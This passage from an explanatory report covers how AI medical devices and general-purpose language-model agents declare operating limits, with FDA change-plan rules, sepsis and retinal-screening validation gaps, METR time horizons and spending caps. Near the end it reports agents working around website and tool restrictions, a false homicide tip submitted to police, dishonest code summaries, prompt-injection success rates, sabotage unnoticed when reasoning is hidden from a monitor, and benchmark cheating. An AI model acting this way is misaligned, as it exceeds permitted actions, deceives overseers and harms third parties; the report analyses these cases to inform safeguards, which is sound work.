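IDx also gave the FDA a protocol stating how large a change to the algorithm would require a new submission. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a later version in June 2021 based on software and usability tests, without new clinical data. Changing the camera took more work. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study at eight practices of a version with a handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view.

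A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for such changes when the FDA authorises the device. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach;
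- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from other makes of camera, and improving results for a subgroup of the approved patients. The device must stay within its intended use and generally within its indications, although the 2024 text allows exceptions such as naming an additional compatible device. A plan for IDx-DR might therefore add a second camera, but it could not add detection of glaucoma.

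Approval in advance spares the maker a new submission, but the maker still has to gather the evidence. Suppose a plan required the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with the new camera to be at least 82%. If the true sensitivity were 87%, the maker would need about 350 patients with the disease for an 80% chance of passing. If one patient in five had the disease, that would mean examining nearly 1,800 people.

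The protocol should keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing a test. When a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record the failure and withhold the update. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or go to court.

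Plans may also cover automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. The FDA calls automatic updating an evolving area and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change by itself. For local versions, the plan should explain which conditions justify a difference. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published guidance on change control plans for software in 2026, intended to bring national rules closer together.

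### Labels and monitoring after sale

FDA recommends that the label say that the device uses machine learning and has a plan for future changes, and warn that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version of the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still require a new submission.

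The update procedures should include monitoring in real use where it applies, and a plan can specify that data drift triggers retraining. These recommendations cover only devices with a change control plan. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers AI devices in general.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency had put it on the second of its two priority lists for fiscal 2026 and has now made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027. The draft covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. Under the draft, labels should explain what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The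 appendices include a format for model cards (DLA Piper, 2025).

Monitoring is less settled. When the FDA published the draft, it asked for comments on whether a performance monitoring plan could be used to reduce risk (Cardiac Interventions Today, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). It raised the subject again in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Makers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But guidance isn't binding, so they have no general duty to keep measuring a device's accuracy unless its authorisation requires it. A gradual fall in sensitivity may produce no reports, because a patient whose disease is missed gets the same result as a healthy one.

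### When the clinic differs from the test

Researchers found such a gap in a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, offered the model to its customers without FDA review. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images.

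Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold tested, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis, about 7% of the cases, whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

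Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, since Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria that differed from Epic's. The timing of the predictions also matters. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) covers about 77,000 patients at the same institution. The model's AUROC was 87% for predictions from the whole stay, but 62% for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have drawn on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. A useful declaration would have stated how sepsis was defined and the point in treatment at which the accuracy figure applied.

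Epic revised the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT, changing the definition of sepsis onset and recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes should make the model suit each hospital better, but they also mean a result from Michigan no longer describes the version in use elsewhere.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system for the same task as IDx-DR. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for poor quality. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, and bright light narrows the pupil, which makes the photograph worse. Slow internet connections added delays. Nurses had to refer patients whose images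 were rejected, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

The 21% isn't directly comparable with the 3.9% of patients who got no result from IDx-DR, because the 3.9% includes only those who still had no result after repeated attempts and eye drops. About 35% of all patients had failed at the first attempt. The Thai clinics show that a quality check can keep bad images away from a network and still make the service impractical. The Google system did well on usable images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested it prospectively in Thai primary care and found a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease.

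### What device summaries leave out

Hospitals often can't find out whether their patients resemble those a device was tested on. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. About 95% gave no demographic data on the people tested, and nearly half did not state the study design. IDx-DR's summary is therefore not typical of what buyers get.

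In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to have problems. But a recall can result from an ordinary software fault, so these figures don't measure how often a model failed because its patient population had changed.

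Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied such changes using records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital. They found shifts in demographics, sources of admission and laboratory tests. Retraining the model when a drift test raised an alarm improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. This worked partly because a hospital learns fairly soon whether a patient has died, whereas the outcomes for many screening devices take years to appear.

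### A large trial and its conditions

Breast screening is a good example, because a missed cancer may come to light only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. Doctors call this an interval cancer. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

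Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% lower reading workload with AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result supports the claim that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better.

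This trial is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images because it covers radiologists' reactions to the software and follows women until their next screening. It supports a claim about one product used under these reading rules by experienced radiologists in a Swedish programme. The trial used one type of mammography machine, and the researchers did not record ethnicity. It did not test the software reading alone or a later version of it. It also does not show how well the software would work in a country such as the United States, where the process is different because a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

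Some of these gaps matter more than others. Swedish results probably carry over to a neighbouring country with the same machines and double reading, but a hospital with another maker's machine has less reason to rely on them.

### Checking at each hospital

One answer is for every hospital to test a model on its own patients before relying on it. The study by Wong and colleagues strongly supports this, because a local test exposed a problem that did not show up in the developer's figures. Many hospitals don't run such tests. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Better-funded hospitals were more likely to do so.

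Besides the cost, a clinic may have too few patients to verify a device's performance. To measure a sensitivity near 87% to within five percentage points, it needs about 174 diseased patients. If 5% of its patients have the disease, it has to give nearly 3,500 people a specialist examination. No single hospital can measure rare outcomes reliably. A clinic that screens 10,000 women can expect about 18 interval cancers, but chance alone could easily make that 10 or 26. Reliably detecting a 12% reduction in interval cancers would take nearly 600,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as in the Swedish trial.

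Ordinary records also lack the outcomes most needed to check a model's performance. Patients with a positive retinal result see a specialist, so the clinic learns how many of those results were right, but patients with a negative result usually go home without further examination. If 5% of patients had the disease and the model were as accurate as IDx-DR, about seven in 1,000 negative results would be wrong, and the clinic would have to examine all 1,000 people to find them. A sepsis alert can lead doctors to treat a patient early and prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the alert. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model without showing its alerts to staff.

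Central approval is therefore better for establishing sensitivity and rare harms, because one large trial can serve thousands of clinics. Local checks are better for measures that vary between sites and quickly become visible, such as the share of images rejected, patients flagged and positive results that turn out to be correct. Michigan could have discovered that the sepsis model flagged 18% of stays without waiting for any diagnoses.

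The division is harder to maintain for models that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. These centres have the data and staff to test their own models. A small clinic with neither depends on the maker, which may already have some of the information. IDx-DR sends every set of photographs to the company's server, which logs each transaction, so the company could count failed images at every site. A clinic where 21% of patients got no result, instead of 4%, would stand out after about a hundred patients.

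## General-purpose language models and agents

IDx-DR receives one kind of photograph and answers one question about it. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, accepts text on any subject and can translate a contract, write a program or discuss a rash. Developers also turn these models into agents by connecting them to tools, such as a web browser, and letting them carry out tasks in many steps.

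### Why parameter ranges fail

The landing cone is defined by a range for each of six quantities. The measurable properties of a text, such as its length and language, are a poor guide to whether a model will handle it correctly. "What is the capital of France?" and "How many people lived in Ardon in 1911?" are both short English questions, but almost any model can answer the first and few could answer the second. Replacing "net" with "gross" in a question about a company's income changes the correct answer, so proving that the model's answer stays the same for similar inputs would be pointless. Dividing the inputs into cells is also hard, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens.

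AI laboratories disclose little about their training data, so a customer can't tell whether an input resembles that data or whether the data included the questions in a published test.

Customers also choose how to use a model after its release, so a bank, a school and a hospital will each use it for a different mix of tasks and see a different error rate. Laboratories, evaluators and customers therefore rely on other limits, on the permitted uses, the length of tasks, the questions a model answers and the actions an agent can take.

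### System cards and usage policies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two forms with different safeguards. The card for the previous version, Claude Fable 5, shows how such documents report test results. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) counted 319 pages in that card and highlighted several of its figures. The table sorts statements from the two cards.

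| Statement | Card | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model is available for general use | Fable 5.1 | Condition, but it excludes almost nothing |
| Safeguards prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Fable 5.1 | Restriction on use |
| One safeguard switches to an Opus model, another model in the Claude family | Fable 5 | Response on exit |
| Adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent succeed 0.41% of the time | Fable 5 | Test result |
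| 4.6% of its code summaries are dishonest | Fable 5 | Test result |

The restriction on cybersecurity tasks is meant to prevent harm, whereas the Texas Instruments datasheet excludes 40 volts because the chip may fail there. Anthropic describes the blocked fields as high-risk and "dual-use", meaning that the same skill can help or harm, so the model may be very good at the tasks it refuses. Usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, also aim to prevent harm. They forbid fraud whether or not the model would do it competently. A customer who follows the policy has permission to use the model but no assurance that its answers are right.

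The fallback to an Opus model is closer to an operating-envelope declaration because it specifies what happens when a request crosses a boundary. Anthropic describes the fallback as one of the safeguards on developing frontier language models.

The test results also need to be stated with their conditions. The 0.41% figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success for each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A declaration about prompt injection therefore has to state how many attempts it covers. In another test, the model could carry out sabotage unnoticed 0% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning, and 9.2% of the time when it stopped writing its reasoning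 out. The 0% result therefore depends on a condition that a customer's software may not meet.

Some statements in system cards rest on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its low concern partly on the claims that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying properties. This is a reasonable way to decide on a release, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, and the comparison doesn't give customers an error rate for any particular task.

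### Task length as a limit

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a task length. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

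1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t.

The curve has the form

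P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any success rate p, the formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizon is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.8, for example, the 80% horizon is about 2.1 hours, and extending the same curve to 99% gives about 2.3 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

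| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest evidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

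The trend is much more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long these take people instead of measuring it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler varied how human times were treated. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) expects a correction for noisy task lengths to lower the horizons of leading models by perhaps 30%.

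The range for GPT-5.6 Sol instead reflects two ways of scoring attempts that METR classified as cheating. According to eWEEK (2026), the lower figure counts them as failures and the higher figure counts them as successes. A customer whose software accepts any program that passes its tests would unknowingly count such attempts as successes too.

The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

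The horizon also applies only to work like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that software can score. The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on AI use inside two laboratories. At 80% success, the METR-style figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

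The worst problem for someone writing a declaration is that a model can be reliable on one task and fail on another of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With METR's mix, repeated attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks, and a reader couldn't tell which ones from their length. A time horizon is useful for comparing models and deciding what to try, but it can't replace a range within which a model works.

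### Declining to answer

A model can also promise to be right when it answers, while keeping the option of not answering. Researchers call this selective prediction. Let s(x) be the model's confidence in its answer to x and λ a threshold. The model answers if s(x) ≥ λ and otherwise abstains. Two numbers then describe it:

- answer rate = (questions answered) / (all questions);
- selective risk = (questions answered wrongly) / (questions answered).

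Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the confidence score helps predict correctness, the risk. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it answers only the 700 it is most confident about, it might get 49 wrong, a risk of 7%. With the top 400, it might get 8 wrong, a risk of 2%. Eight errors in 400 answers would show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3.6%, so a developer could promise an error rate of at most 4% at an answer rate of about 40%. If the confidence score did not predict correctness at all, the risk would stay near 20% at every threshold. The three monitors on the runway detector came close to this, since the error rate was only slightly lower on the images they accepted.

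The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often leading models guess on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It calls this figure the hallucination rate, which makes it easy to misread. The denominator is the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a model's answers are wrong. If a is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and g its guessing rate, then

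selective risk = (1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g).

Users can trust the answers of two models about equally even if the models guess at very different rates. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, so 13.0% of its answers are wrong. Another answers only 20% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest, so 13.8% of its answers are wrong. If both had answered half the questions correctly and guessed at the same rates as before, 37.5% of the first model's answers and 3.8% of the second's would have been wrong.

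The guessing rate also does not count unnecessary refusals, so a model that declined every question would score 0%. A declaration should therefore give both the answer rate and the selective risk for a stated kind of question. Both would change with the mix of questions, as the pedestrian detector's error rate did with the share of night images.

### Limits on actions

An agent's owner can restrict what the agent can do without restricting its inputs. Permissions determine which files, websites and tools it can use, and a spending cap limits its purchases. If the payment system blocks everything above $50 a day and someone reviews the account weekly, the agent can spend at most $350 before anyone notices. Like the promise a fallback controller supports, this limit doesn't depend on how well the learned component works, so it holds even if every decision the agent makes is wrong.

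Whether an agent stays within its declared operating envelope depends on something other than the model enforcing the limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what happened when Claude models met various restrictions on real websites. In one case, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In others, it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so even limits built into software can be bypassed. Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction to continue.

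In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled it in, stating that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The runway detector had a similar omission, since nobody had listed camera noise as a condition.

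Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal, and the police site had marked the false tip as spam. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented it, because sending a tip costs nothing.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a much stronger limit than an instruction, but it rules out even harmless online tasks. A narrower limit would let the agent read pages but have the browser hold each form until a person approves it. The person would have to read each form carefully, which is unlikely if the agent submits hundreds a day.

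### Outside the trusted part of the system

Engineers who want to use such models in cars or drones face the same choice between trusting the model and restricting it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for restricting foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, including those that interpret images as well as text. It argues for separating a model's capability from its authority, so that the model may propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only if an independent mechanism accepts it.

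During development, the model can draft a specification, a test or a piece of code, and a conventional program such as a proof checker accepts or rejects the draft. If the program rejects it, it gives a reason or a counterexample, and the model tries again. For example, the tool TARGET uses a foundation model to translate traffic rules into a simple formal language. Other software checks the translation and turns it into driving scenarios for a simulator. A mistake by the model may waste time, but it can do damage only if the checks miss it.

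In operation, the model can turn camera images into a list of objects, with the position and certainty of each. Conventional software then reasons about the list. The component has a contract that states its assumptions, such as sensor quality, weather and delay, and the properties its output should have. If an assumption fails, the component reports "unknown". The contract is close to an operating-envelope declaration for a single component. A monitor and a verified safe controller back up the component, in a version of the Simplex architecture.

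The proposal's weak point is the list of objects. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on an incomplete description of the scene. A proof checker can catch a bad proof because correctness has an exact definition, but no program has a definition of "everyone on this road" to check the list against. The proposal therefore works best for drafting code and specifications. For perception, the system still needs a second sensor or performance tests like those the runway detector needs. Rules such as "select a safe landing site" also have to be made precise before software can enforce them.

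Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda but don't test the complete arrangement. They would start with tasks that have an exact check, then move to whole systems, and then to models for specified domains. They consider verifying the unrestricted behaviour of a general-purpose model a worthwhile long-term challenge, but they don't think anyone should have to wait for it before using such models in systems whose safety depends on other parts.

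### Approving a use instead of the model

Limiting a general model to a narrow use supplies most of what it otherwise lacks. For example, an online shop might want a language model to handle refund requests. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part | Declaration for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Conditions | English emails of up to 500 words about one order from the past 90 days, with an order number that the shop's database contains |
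| Performance | At most 2% wrong decisions among the requests it decides, and a decision on at least 60% of requests |
| Evidence | 149 decisions on emails from different customers, all correct when staff check them |
| Limits on actions | Read order records; refund up to $50 per order and $500 a day, enforced by the payment system |
| Response on exit | Pass the email to an employee |

The shop knows its usage mix from last year's emails. At an answer rate of 60%, it needs to test about 250 of them to get 149 decisions. Those tests reveal little about attackers, who will write emails designed to trick the model into paying. However clever those emails are, the daily limit caps the loss at $500.

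Regulators already consider other machine learning systems for specific uses, without having to decide whether neural networks are safe in general. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for one disease and one camera, and the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace covers a neural network only for recommending a cruising altitude.

Language models have too many uses for anyone to approve individually, but most of those uses don't need a regulator's approval. A shop can write and test its own declaration, and regulators can limit approval to uses such as diagnosis or flight, where they already examine the product. Checking whether an input falls within the declared envelope is harder. Software can look up an order number, but deciding whether an email concerns a refund takes judgement about language, so the check may need a learned component with its own error rate.

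Approving uses of a model also can't replace testing the model itself. Help with a cyberattack is dangerous whatever the model's official purpose, and a tendency to work around restrictions could appear in a refund assistant as easily as in a browsing agent. Laboratories are best placed to test for both, since one set of tests serves every customer. The shop has to tie its declaration to a fixed version of the model and repeat its 149 checks when the laboratory replaces that version.
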